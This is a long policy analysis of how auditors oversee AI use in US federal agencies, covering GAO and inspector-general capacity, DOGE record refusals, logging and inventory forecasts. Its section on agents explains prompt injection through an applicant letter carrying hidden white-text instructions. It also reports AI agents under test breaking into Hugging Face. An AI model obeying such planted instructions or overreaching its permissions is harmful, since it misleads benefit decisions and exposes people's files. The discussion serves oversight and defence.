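| DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems, April 2026 | 0 of 6 | September 2026 |

The government-wide AI figure is low, but it is close to the data center program's figure at a similar age. Agencies did most of what GAO asked on data centers within five years of March 2018, when the program's record suggested they would ignore it.

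Yearly audits and easier targets helped improve the data center figure. The rules behind the AI recommendations have also changed, but that has mostly caused delay. When GAO made the recommendations, OMB had not yet written its AI guidance, so agencies could not plan how to follow it. OMB then replaced the guidance 13 months after issuing it.

By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of GAO's AI recommendations, all at OMB, OPM and Transportation. GAO describes two of them, and both are modest. OPM listed the government's job rotation programs and worked out how they could spread AI skills, and Transportation sent OMB a plan for following its guidance. Few agencies refused openly. Ten of the 19 agreed with GAO, three agreed in part, four took no position, and two disagreed with one recommendation each. Most of the other agencies had not finished carrying out their recommendations.

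Agencies seem to find it easier to write a document than to hire people or check facts. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a comprehensive AI strategy, and it closed that recommendation after the department published a new strategy in November 2023. But GAO's earlier recommendations on the department's AI workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

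Congress has used public grades to pressure agencies. In November 2015 the House Oversight Committee began grading the 24 largest agencies on how well they carried out the 2014 technology law. The first scorecard had no As, two Bs, five Cs, fourteen Ds and three Fs. In August 2020 every agency passed for the first time. The committee has added and dropped categories, so later grades aren't strictly comparable with the first.

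The scorecard probably influenced agencies, since a chief information officer could show a bad grade to the agency head and ask for help. But its effect is hard to isolate, because the grades rose while GAO was auditing the same agencies under the same law, and there was no ungraded group for comparison.

The grades were also a poor guide to some of the underlying work. By 2020 nearly every agency had an A for its inventory of software licenses, yet in 2024 GAO still found the license data inconsistent. An AI scorecard that gave an A for a complete inventory form would have the same weakness. Homeland Security's 2026 inventory might earn an A, even though it gives no error rate for the facial recognition app that immigration agents use.

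### Inspectors general since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired the inspectors general of 18 agencies. Among Cabinet-level agencies, only the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs, according to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025). By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge declined to reinstate them, the Washington Examiner reported.

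Over 55% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts have been left vacant, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from the advocacy group CREW. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an August 2026 investigation, found no Senate-confirmed head at the watchdog offices of the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency or the US Agency for International Development. An acting head can run an office during a vacancy, but the law limits how long an acting head may serve. In September 2026, GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported a breach of that limit at the Education Department's inspector general's office, and GAO sent Congress a similar notice about Commerce.

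Filling the inspector general posts has not settled whether the overseers can do their work. Eleven current and former staff members told NOTUS that some of the new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that violate their offices' legal independence. One acting inspector general was more positive in July 2026, calling this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the government's focus on fraud (Newhouse 2026, *Despite firings, acting IG says it’s “the best time*).

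The offices have also shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service calculates that the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. The administration had not expected to reach that level until the end of fiscal 2027. Government Executive reports that Congress rejected many of the cuts the president requested for agencies in fiscal 2026, so it could slow the decline.

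In the first half of fiscal 2026, Cabinet inspectors general also issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than they averaged in 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of that half-year and could account for the entire 15% drop in audits, so the figure is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it looks. But the shutdown cannot account for all of the 66% drop in audit reports at Education. Education, Treasury and Housing and Urban Development had both the deepest staff cuts, between 25% and 31%, and the steepest declines in investigations, between 54% and 59%.

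The Partnership for Public Service points out that investigations are mostly optional and therefore the first work to be cut. The same applies to audits of AI. The law requires inspectors general to review their agency's information security every year, but no law required VA's inspector general to look at how clinicians use chat tools. A smaller office will do the required work first, and a new emphasis on fraud will compete for the remaining staff's time.

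Even so, inspector general offices produced some of the best evidence about federal AI after the firings. The VA's inspector general was among those removed in January 2025, and 17 months later the office published its review of chat tools. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on the IRS's data checks in September 2026. Both audits needed staff who understood the technology, and an office that loses such people may take years to replace them.

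Joint work is more vulnerable. The inspectors general's council, CIGIE, coordinated the 2014 review of cloud contracts at 19 agencies. OMB withheld the council's funding for fiscal 2026, which CREW says left it completely unable to operate for a time. The council has since resumed at least some work, including publishing its guide to cloud security in 2026. The government has had no joint review of AI on the scale of the 2014 cloud review.

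### When agencies do not answer

Auditors need the agency's records as well as enough staff. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out what DOGE's teams could do in six agencies' computer systems, and whether the agencies had made the teams follow security rules. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) describes an audit that mostly failed. Four agencies said the teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal and financial information, but GAO could not establish whether team members could view or change personal data.

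| Agency | Access to systems | Security controls | Reason for withholding information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Limited documents | Lawsuits or the nature of the information; undue burden |
| Education | Partial answer | Limited documents | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | Limited documents | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
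| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial answer | No answer | GAO lacked authority for the audit |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer | None given |
| Veterans Affairs | No answer | No answer | None given |

GAO found that the Education Department had signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members. GAO asked repeatedly for the sixth but never received it. The consumer bureau showed that six members had received a privacy briefing and four had finished security training, but gave no evidence about the rest.

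*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the consumer bureau told GAO its requests showed "a fundamental lack of understanding" of how the executive branch manages personnel. GAO replied that the law entitles it to the information, and that it routinely gets such records for other security audits and keeps them confidential.

The oceanic agency's lawyer objected that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. Democrats had requested the audit while Republicans controlled both chambers. The objection may soon matter less, because a committee chair's request would not raise the same question, and Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, expects the Democrat Patty Murray to chair the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2027.

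An agency that does answer GAO's questions may benefit. GAO reported in April 2026 that it had found no evidence of DOGE staff entering the National Labor Relations Board's systems in the three months it checked. At the Treasury, GAO found that a DOGE team member with broad access to payment systems had failed to secure information properly. The bureau that runs those systems agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations, took no position on the others and had carried out none by September. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in August that another GAO review, on DOGE's size and conflict-of-interest rules, met similar refusals.

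None of this was about AI, and the refusals may be specific to DOGE, which was politically sensitive and the subject of several lawsuits. VA and the Small Business Administration ignored GAO's questions about DOGE, but during the same period they cooperated with its AI audits and agreed with the recommendations. However, OMB officials declined to meet with GAO for its review of AI requirements, even though that review involved no secret data.

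The DOGE audit matters for AI agents. To check an agent that works inside a payment system, an auditor would need to know which systems it can enter, whether it can change data, and who approved its permissions. GAO asked the six agencies the same questions about people. An agency that will not answer them about six employees could also refuse to answer them about an agent, and auditors couldn't interview the agent afterwards as they would a human witness.

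### Who leads GAO

On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to a 15-year term as comptroller general, the head of GAO. OMB's management side includes the office of the federal chief information officer, which oversees the AI memos. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he will be in charge of auditing policies that his own office issued. Krawzak calls the move from a top OMB post to GAO unprecedented.

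By law, a ten-member commission from Congress recommends candidates for GAO chief. It must give the president at least three names, according to Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that considered the nomination, accused Republicans of skipping that step. Ueland, the nominee, told the committee, "I'm not here as a plant," and said he had hardly discussed the job with his boss, OMB director Russ Vought, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*

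By December 1 the committee had advanced the nomination. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was blocking it from being included in a single vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). John Curtis, another Republican, was concerned that the choice was too partisan for an independent post with such a long term.

Supporters of a new direction argue that GAO is already politically slanted. Vought called it "hyper partisan" after it found that the president had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. The administration also says that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over executive agencies. Someone who holds that view could hardly defend GAO's right to the DOGE records, so Ueland's position on access to agency records would matter as much as his choice of subjects.

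A comptroller general cannot drop the audits that Congress requires by law, and GAO normally does those that committees request. But the comptroller general also starts some reviews without a mandate or request, including the 2025 review that counted the AI recommendations agencies had carried out. A new leader could end such reviews without announcing it. The Pentagon review is safer because a provision in a Senate committee's report called for it.

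Congress has so far kept GAO's budget roughly level, although House appropriators proposed in 2025 to cut it by about half.

### Which uses of AI leave a record

Even with an agency's full cooperation, an auditor can examine only what the agency has kept. In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance on when agencies must keep AI material as federal records. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, explains that using AI does not by itself create a record, and that whether one is created depends on what the employee does next.

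Agencies should keep a prompt or its output if staff rely on it to make a decision, use it for official business, share it or put it into an agency system. They should also keep models and code that they developed or commissioned.

Agencies need not keep results that nobody used, private meeting notes, or other AI material made for "personal convenience". They also need not keep commercial software such as ChatGPT or Gemini if they have not significantly modified it, or data that the government uses but does not own.

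Each agency decides how to classify each item. The National Archives recommends that agencies write a formal AI policy with their lawyers and technology staff.

Suppose a benefits examiner asks a chat tool whether an applicant qualifies. The exchange is a record if she relies on the answer, but if she ignores it and works from the file, she may delete the exchange as an unused result. Usually only she knows whether she relied on the answer, and even she may not be sure, since a plausible answer can influence a person who intends to ignore it. She therefore decides whether to keep the evidence of her own reliance on the tool.

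OPM allows résumé tools on the condition that officials judge applicants for themselves. That condition is hard to check for the same reason. An auditor would want to compare the AI's summary with the official's written reasons, but if the office treated the summaries as a convenience and deleted them, the auditor has nothing to compare those reasons with.

An agency that uses a commercial model keeps the prompt and the answer but not the model. The State Department changed the model behind its chatbot within four days. To learn whether a mistake was rare or happened every time, an auditor would have to run the prompt again on the old model, which the supplier may have retired.

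The exemption for convenience is still defensible. The government's discounted AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May 2026. If each made ten requests a working day, agencies would have more than 34 million exchanges a day to classify, and most would be about tasks like wording an email. Keeping them all could make the important ones hard to find and would probably make staff reluctant to use the tools. Some software also stores conversations automatically, so evidence may survive until the system deletes it, even if no one declares it a record.

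A cheaper safeguard would be to mark the documents that AI helped write. VA patient records don't show which notes AI helped write, so even an auditor with every file would not know which ones to read. If the notes were marked, auditors would need the exchanges with the AI for only a sample of them.

### Auditors use AI too

Auditors may recover some of their lost capacity by using the tools they audit. VA's inspector general used Copilot Chat in its review of chat tools and also uses it to audit health care facilities. Staff run interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and physical observations through it, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026).

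GAO (2026) published an AI strategy in August. It plans to train its staff, improve its data and continuously monitor the cost and performance of its AI, both overall and for each use. OMB requires monitoring only for high-impact AI, so GAO's plan is stricter than the rule it audits other agencies against.

An office that has lost 19% of its staff needs each remaining person to produce about 23% more to keep up. That seems achievable for the part of an audit that consists of reading. An auditor checking 400 contracts for missing security terms could have a model flag the ones likely to lack them, then read those and a sample of the rest to see what the model missed. Without that sample, the audit would omit anything the model missed, and readers of the report could not tell.

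AI could also let GAO search for AI uses missing from agency inventories, an audit GAO has not attempted. A model could compare an agency's inventory with its software purchases, security authorizations and internal websites, and list any AI missing from the inventory. Such a search might have found the Small Business Administration's unreported fraud tool. GAO would need the agency to hand over its purchase and security records.

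## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The older audits covered server rooms, software licenses and rented computing. Language models differ from all of these, and some of the differences make the old record too optimistic as a guide to AI, while others make it too pessimistic.

### Errors that look like good answers

Staff could generally tell when an older system had failed to do its job, such as when a cloud service went down. Some faults were silent, since a hacker can copy files for months without anyone noticing. But a language model's mistakes are harder to spot because it usually writes just as fluently when it gets a fact wrong as when it is right. An agency will therefore be slower to notice that its AI is making mistakes than the record of older systems suggests.

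An audit of a simpler kind of chatbot helps show the difference. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), a June report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), covers the IRS's chat services for people who owe tax or are late with a return. One of these is a scripted chatbot, running since December 2021, that picks from prewritten answers and uses no generative AI. In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through its menus and typed 53 terms into its search box.

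| Test | Fell short | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Menu paths | 29 responses in 206 paths (14%) | Broken links; a link to a form with no instructions for filling it in |
| Search terms | 44 of 53 terms (83%) | "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu; some terms returned computer code |

These are counts of unhelpful answers, and TIGTA did not report how many answers were factually wrong. The 53 terms were the auditors' own test list, so the failure rate for what taxpayers type may not be 83%.

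We can't estimate from the audit how often a language model would mislead taxpayers. Most of the failures were obvious, since someone who types "Debit Card" and gets the opening menu knows to look elsewhere. A language model would almost certainly have replied with a paragraph about debit cards. It would probably have helped more people, but those who got a wrong answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

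The audit's findings on oversight apply better to AI. The IRS ran its scripted chatbot for more than three years without assessing its accuracy, even though the chatbot had a limited number of answers and an employee could have read them all. Taxpayers who finished a session without asking for a person got a two-question survey and a message thanking them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told TIGTA that they did not collect or review the responses. A language model composes new answers each time, so no employee could read them all in advance, and checking them would take more effort than the IRS put into checking its scripted chatbot.

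### Products that change after the review

Cloud providers have always updated their software without asking each customer. An email service still delivers email after an update, but an updated generative model may summarize the same medical record differently. Even without an update, identical inputs may produce different outputs, as GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will work next month than it was for older software.

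Updates can also help, because a supplier that fixes a fault in a model fixes it for every agency using that version. Models have improved quickly, so most updates probably make them better. But a model can improve on average and still get worse at one office's task. GSA's new contract clause requires suppliers to report changes that materially worsen a model, though a supplier can't report a decline on a task it has never seen.

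Suppliers can add AI to software that an agency already owns by sending an update, which could not happen with data centers. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) gives examples of AI inside existing tools, such as drafting features in office software and the routing of help-desk tickets. GSA requires a new security authorization when AI is added to an existing tool. That is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the new feature. GSA looks for AI in authorizations, budget reviews and requests for new software, which should catch purchases more reliably than updates. The data center lists took five years to fill in, and even that record is too optimistic a guide to how well agencies will find AI added through updates.

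An agency could also say what each server was for, but employees can find new uses for a chat tool at any time, so the risk depends more on the use than on the product. In a June 2026 privacy assessment of its own use of USAi, its shared AI platform, GSA (2026) warned that without ongoing review, uses may expand beyond the documented ones, and that staff may wrongly assume the tool is suitable for everything. GSA relies on training and on a committee that approves each use, but the committee can judge only the uses it knows about. At VA, clinicians were writing patient notes with chat tools that had none of the high-impact safeguards.

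### Agents and hostile text

Auditors of older systems often check whether employees have more access than they need. Excess access did less harm than it might have, partly because people are slow. Suppose a tax examiner needs about 40 files a day but can open 200,000. An AI agent with her permissions could read them all before anyone reviewed a log, either by mistake or under an attacker's control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

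GAO's options for policymakers to limit such risks include human authorization for consequential actions, better methods of identifying agents, and a ban on autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. GAO does not formally recommend any of them. They concern AI that defends computer networks, but the first two would suit an agent in a benefits office equally well. Human authorization becomes a weak safeguard when one person must approve 300 steps a day, because that person will soon stop reading them.

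Attackers can also target a language model through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An applicant could add a line in white type to a letter, telling any AI that reads it to report that the applicant qualifies. With a chat tool, the likely result is a bad summary, but an agent that can also send email might forward other people's files.

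Prompt injection is harder to detect than the closest older threat, the malicious attachment, because security software can often recognize an attachment as a program, while a hostile instruction looks like ordinary text. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, treats prompt injection as a persistent risk of routine government use of generative AI, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Its evidence on adoption comes from the states and territories, where 82% of chief information officers said in 2025 that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

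AI also makes the old faults more dangerous. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Agencies that neglected to monitor their cloud systems in 2023 faced fewer attackers able to work at that scale. Defenders can also use AI to search code for flaws and analyze large amounts of network data, so the net effect is uncertain. GAO's report draws on published research, interviews and a meeting of experts, and gives no failure rate for agencies.

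### Why security authorization covers so little

An authorization deals mainly with whether the service hosting a model protects an agency's data. GSA's assessment of USAi lists the usual controls, such as encryption, login checks, limits on each person's access, activity logs and automatic vulnerability scans. These controls are useful, but a model could cite a regulation that doesn't exist even if all of them worked. The assessment also states that the AI's responses "are not independently verified" unless the office using them does so.

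| Difference | Does authorizing the hosting service deal with it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that look right | No |
| The supplier changes the model | Partly. Customers may get notice of significant changes, but an update can alter answers without weakening security |
| AI arrives in installed software | Only if someone notices and reopens the review |
| Staff find new purposes | Partly. The authorization limits how sensitive the data may be, not what staff ask |
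| Agents act with broad permissions | Partly. It covers accounts and access, but the agency decides what the agent may do |
| Text carries hostile instructions | Very little. Scans look for flaws in software |

NIST, the federal standards institute, is trying to fill some of these gaps by drafting additions to its standard security controls for four uses of AI: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. The additions should help with hostile text and agents' permissions. But they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so an office will still have to check for itself whether a model gives good answers about the office's rules.

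Jennifer Franks, a GAO cybersecurity director, said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that agencies should consider the model together with its data, prompts, interfaces and downstream actions. Much of that is outside a supplier's control. The cloud record is too optimistic a guide to AI, because even a perfect authorization would address less of the risk of a chat tool than of an email service.

### What is easier with AI

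The differences that raise risk come with the product. The ones that lower it depend on an agency setting something up.

Language models are easier for agencies to find than data centers were. Data center lists took years partly because the rooms were spread over thousands of sites, while most language models come from a few suppliers that know which accounts exist and bill for them. Shutting off access is also quicker, since GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi on the day of the president's order. Agencies can therefore find or shut off a chat tool faster than the record of past mandates suggests. That record may be about right for AI connected to many other systems, since the Pentagon needed more than seven months.

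A larger advantage is that an agency can send every request through a central gateway. An employee logs in and types a request, and the gateway records it, passes it to a model, and records the reply. Other software can send requests the same way. This gives the agency one place to count users, restrict access and switch models, whereas agencies had nothing comparable for server rooms.

USAi is the best-documented federal example. GSA launched it in August 2025, and more than 20 agencies had it by that December, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). It measures or records:

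- **Use:** how often and how intensively staff use AI, which parts of the agency they work in, and what categories of task they do.
- **Content:** prompts, responses, uploaded files, and users' ratings and comments.
- **Cost:** which models staff choose and how many tokens they consume. Tokens are the small units of text by which many suppliers bill.
- **Model quality:** performance, safety and bias, on standard tests or on tests that an agency writes.

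With cost records like these, agencies could have answered the question about the cloud that they could not answer in 2019. Such records let an agency work out when a license for each employee becomes cheaper than paying by use. Early demonstrations also included support for AI inventories, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). A gateway could supply the number of users, which OMB does not request on its form.

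#### What the logs showed at GSA

GSA had already used logs to study GSA chat, an in-house chatbot it launched in March 2025. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* covers the first five weeks, when 3,959 employees, about 35% of the staff, tried the chatbot. Half of them sent six prompts or fewer, and 82% used only the default model.

GSA also surveyed its staff, and 209 of the 281 respondents (74%) had used the tool. Without the logs, GSA might have believed that three quarters of its employees were users. The survey ran a few weeks later, which could explain a little of the gap between the survey and the logs, but GSA found that frequent users were more likely to respond. An agency that compiles its AI inventory by asking people what they use may well get a similarly skewed answer.

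GSA chat's logs did not cover other AI tools, which 39 of the 72 respondents who had never used GSA chat were using. GSA recommended tracking all forms of generative AI consistently. Only 16% of users had rated any response, so ratings would be a poor way to find errors. Changing the default model would also change the tool for the 82% of users who rely on that default.

A log can show that an examiner asked an AI system about an applicant, but not whether the answer was right. A gateway also does not restrict anything by itself. FedTech reports that USAi adds no governance constraints beyond those in the models and leaves agencies to apply their own.

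#### Logs that auditors can use

The IRS's central records of its chats were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at the same time, although the system allowed only three. For 2023 and 2024, the records contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended, but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew the totals did not match and did not investigate. TIGTA found that staff sometimes entered several codes for a chat, or none.

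Logs may also be deleted before auditors can read them. The IRS system supplied 18 months of data, so TIGTA, which began work in August 2024, could see nothing from before February 2023. GSA keeps raw USAi conversations for only 30 days. It also keeps redacted copies for analysis, which would help auditors unless the redactions removed the facts that mattered. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the other agencies on the platform manage their own logs and may use them to support audits by inspectors general and GAO, but the system deletes those logs after a limited period.

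Agencies have good reason to delete the logs quickly, because they can contain personal information and would be valuable to a thief. Keeping only a random sample for two or three years would put less data at risk than keeping every log, and auditors would still have records to examine.

It is unclear how many agencies will keep using the gateway. According to USAi's *Partnerships* page, the free trial has ended, and GSA is still setting rates for a permanent service. Agencies that buy chat tools directly from suppliers can still log requests, but each will have to set up its own logging.

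#### Cheap tests, if someone runs them

A computer can put thousands of questions to a language model overnight. It can also repeat each question, which matters because the model's answers may vary. If a model gets a particular question wrong one time in 20, a single test will probably miss the fault, but 60 runs have about a 95% chance of catching it. At a cent a run, that costs 60 cents.

Repeated tests can also reveal a change that the supplier has not reported. An office could keep 1,000 questions with known answers and run them after each update. If accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, the office would usually detect the drop. With only 100 questions, it usually couldn't distinguish the drop from chance.

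USAi lets agencies do this. Its administrator console runs standard sets of tests, lets an agency add its own, and exports the results for auditors. In FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, described head-to-head comparisons of models. According to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2026), the agency had an agreement with GSA to test models as of March and expected to try several uses. These sources describe what agencies can test but give no results.

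GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in cybersecurity, for either attack or defense. That is a serious problem for an agency buying a tool to defend its network. It matters less to a benefits office, which can write its own test from old cases with known outcomes.

The record of past mandates therefore understates agencies' ability to test AI, but it may still be a fair guide to how much testing they will do. The IRS could easily have afforded to check its chatbot's 206 menu paths and 53 search terms, but it did not begin correcting the answers until TIGTA had tested them.

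## Expectations and risk points for language models in agencies

The best guide to how much testing and checking agencies will do is what they did under earlier mandates. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners tend to concentrate on the project in front of them and neglect the results of similar ones. Kahneman later called forecasting from a project's own details the inside view, and forecasting from the results of similar projects the outside view.

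### Forecasting from a base rate

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's account of being on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still guessed as low as everyone else. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

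Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurred in that class.
3. Place the new project within that distribution.

Some users add a fourth step, adjusting the result for how the new project differs, as in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017). The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

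The method suits federal technology less well. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reviewed several hundred transport forecasts, whereas auditors have checked only about four comparable federal lists: data centers, software licenses, cloud systems and connected devices. Up to 24 agencies filled in each list, but they followed the same instructions and deadlines, so 23 incomplete data center inventories are closer to one observation than to 23.

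GAO also did most of the judging, usually by checking whether an agency had completed the paperwork. If that test is too harsh or too lenient, the error affects every base rate. What agencies had to count also changed, as OMB redefined "data center" in 2011, 2012 and 2019. A railway's cost, by comparison, means much the same at the start and end of construction.

Flyvbjerg warns that a good reference class is hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. The second limit matters most for AI agents, because they can take actions on their own, which neglected servers could not. Base rates from the older mandates can help predict what auditors will find, but not how bad a rare failure could be.

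### When will the AI inventories be dependable?

The data center record is detailed enough for one full calculation. By GAO's test, an inventory is "complete" if the agency has filled in the required information. Here, it is "dependable" if it also lists nearly everything the agency runs.

OMB ordered the data center inventories in February 2010, and in July 2011 GAO found one complete. GAO's follow-up notes show that seven of the other agencies had filled the gaps in theirs by May 2014 and an eighth by July 2014. At least six more followed between May and July 2015, and all 22 had finished by August 2015. These are the dates of GAO's checks, so some agencies may have finished earlier.

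The AI forecast depends on the starting point. The table shows the time from each of three starting points to May 2014 and to August 2015, then applies the same intervals to AI.

| Starting point | Data centers | AI inventories | Forecast for complete AI inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order | February 2010, then 51 to 66 months | December 2020 | March 2025 to June 2026 |
| GAO's first audit | July 2011, then 34 to 49 months | December 2023 | October 2026 to January 2028 |
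| Latest major change in the rules | March 2012, then 26 to 41 months | June 2025 | August 2027 to November 2028 |

The forecast that counts from the date of the order has already proved wrong. GSA's inventory still lacked risk levels in April 2026, and GAO's public list still shows all 15 of its inventory recommendations as open, though GAO's notes on them date from 2024. The forecast that counts from the latest rules is the most plausible, because agencies can hardly get their inventories right while the reporting form keeps changing. A reasonable range for complete inventories is therefore late 2026 to late 2028, with the later half more likely.

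Dependable AI inventories should take longer. After every data center inventory was complete, the total number of data centers reported still rose by 14% between November 2015 and August 2017. It then rose by less than 1% in a year, which suggests that agencies had found most of the data centers they would find. Adding those roughly two years gives an estimate of late 2028 to late 2030 for dependable AI inventories.

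Some features of AI should shorten that wait and others should lengthen it, so it seems fair to keep the same range but have less confidence in it.

Even 2030 is optimistic, for two reasons. Congress required AI inventories only through 2027, so the legal duty ends before then. OMB can also change the definition at any time. In June 2019, it told agencies to stop reporting thousands of data center rooms, after the data center total had been steady for less than two years.

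Until then, the first total OMB publishes each year is best treated as provisional. FedScoop reports that the 2024 list began with about 1,700 uses and grew to 2,133, after several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline. The 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory are 69% more than the revised 2024 total but more than double the first one.

### Eight expectations through 2027

The probabilities below are judgments made by adjusting the base rate for the reasons given. The rows are in order of when each could be checked.

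| Expectation | Base rate | Adjustment for AI | Evidence from 2026 | Probability | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 12% of uses in the 2026 inventory carry the high-impact label | The share fell from about 16% to 12% in a year | Down: routine uses multiply faster than medical or police ones | Energy and others removed labels; OPM's memo excuses many hiring tools | 70% | OMB's combined 2026 inventory, probably spring 2027 |
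| VA's inspector general closes all three chat tool recommendations on time | Agencies met none of 15 target dates on AI, but Homeland Security once carried out eight of eight within a year | Up: VA has started work | All three were open in June | 20% | The inspector general's status page, April 30, 2027 |
| Most large agencies with a discounted chat tool still pay the same supplier a year later | Agencies had kept 10 of the 13 AI tools GAO reviewed | Down: rivals compete, and a chat tool's model can change in days | State switched in four days, but under a presidential order | 70% | Contract records, October 2027 |
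| Auditors find unlisted AI at a large agency other than Homeland Security or SBA | Both agencies where someone compared lists had omissions, as Energy did with data centers | None: bills help, updates hurt | SBA left out a fraud pilot | 80% | Audit reports through December 2027 |
| GAO closes at least 10 of its 15 inventory recommendations | At the same age, at least 14 of 22 data center inventories were complete | Down: changing forms, no yearly audit | Homeland Security's form had the required information | 35% | GAO's public list, December 31, 2027 |
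| Auditors find another large agency using a chat tool for apparently high-impact work without the safeguards | One of one: VA | Up: most large agencies have such tools. Down: few auditors have looked | SBA disputes a label with its inspector general | 60% | Audit reports through December 2027 |
| FedRAMP rejects or suspends a widely used AI service over security | None of one: it authorized GCC High | Up slightly: measurements are harder to dispute than missing diagrams | Use again ran ahead of review | 5% | FedRAMP's marketplace, December 31, 2027 |
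| GAO reports that an agency withheld records from an AI audit | Two of 24 agencies did not supply workforce data; none of six fully answered on DOGE | Down: most AI audits are less political. Up: agents' permissions are sensitive | VA and SBA cooperated on AI while ignoring questions about DOGE | 50% | GAO reports through December 2027 |

If the probabilities are about right, roughly four of the eight events should happen. If fewer than two or more than six happen, something was wrong with the base rates or the adjustments.

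The VA forecast needs the most explanation. Eight agencies gave GAO target dates between September 2024 and January 2025 for carrying out 15 of its December 2023 recommendations on AI. By July 2025, GAO had credited them with none of the 15. A standard rule for small samples, (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), then gives a 6% chance of success next time. But the White House was replacing the rules behind those promises, so the 15 failures largely share one cause. The same rule gives 50% if they count as a single failure and Homeland Security's eight quick fixes count as a single success.

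VA's case resembles Homeland Security's, since it concerns one department and a few tools. But part of VA's plan depends on the Defense Department, and VA OIG says it will check that VA's changes have been "effective and sustained", which takes time after the changes are made. The estimated chance that VA meets the date is therefore 20%, although it could do most of the work by April and still miss the date.

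The Pentagon offers two similar tests. In 2022, GAO recommended that the department define who is responsible for what when its organizations work together on AI. Officials expected to publish the main document soon after October 2024, but GAO now reports their estimate as April 2027. GAO also recommended that the department define and identify its AI workforce, with a reported target of the end of March 2027. The department is less likely to meet the March date than the April one because, according to its plan, it needs more money to finish the workforce task.

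SBA provides the best current evidence that omissions recur. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September advisory in which the agency's inspector general found that SBA had not convened its AI board or set up a way to identify high-impact uses. Its inventory left out a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, the same purpose as the tool from 2021 that it had failed to report. SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud pilot in January 2026, so it might argue that the project belonged on the next year's list. The inspector general considers the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. SBA accepted all six of the advisory's recommendations.

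Half of these forecasts depend on someone carrying out an audit. Inspectors general's offices have fewer staff, so anyone checking the results should count the audits as well as the findings, because a drop in findings could reflect fewer audits.

The table does not forecast harm because the record has no base rate for it. Auditors have counted missing entries, controls and signatures, but the AI audits have not traced an injury or a wrongly denied benefit to a language model. A fair guess is a 20% chance that an audit will do so by the end of 2027. The main doubt is whether anyone could trace such an error, rather than whether one will occur.

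### Risk points, most worrying first

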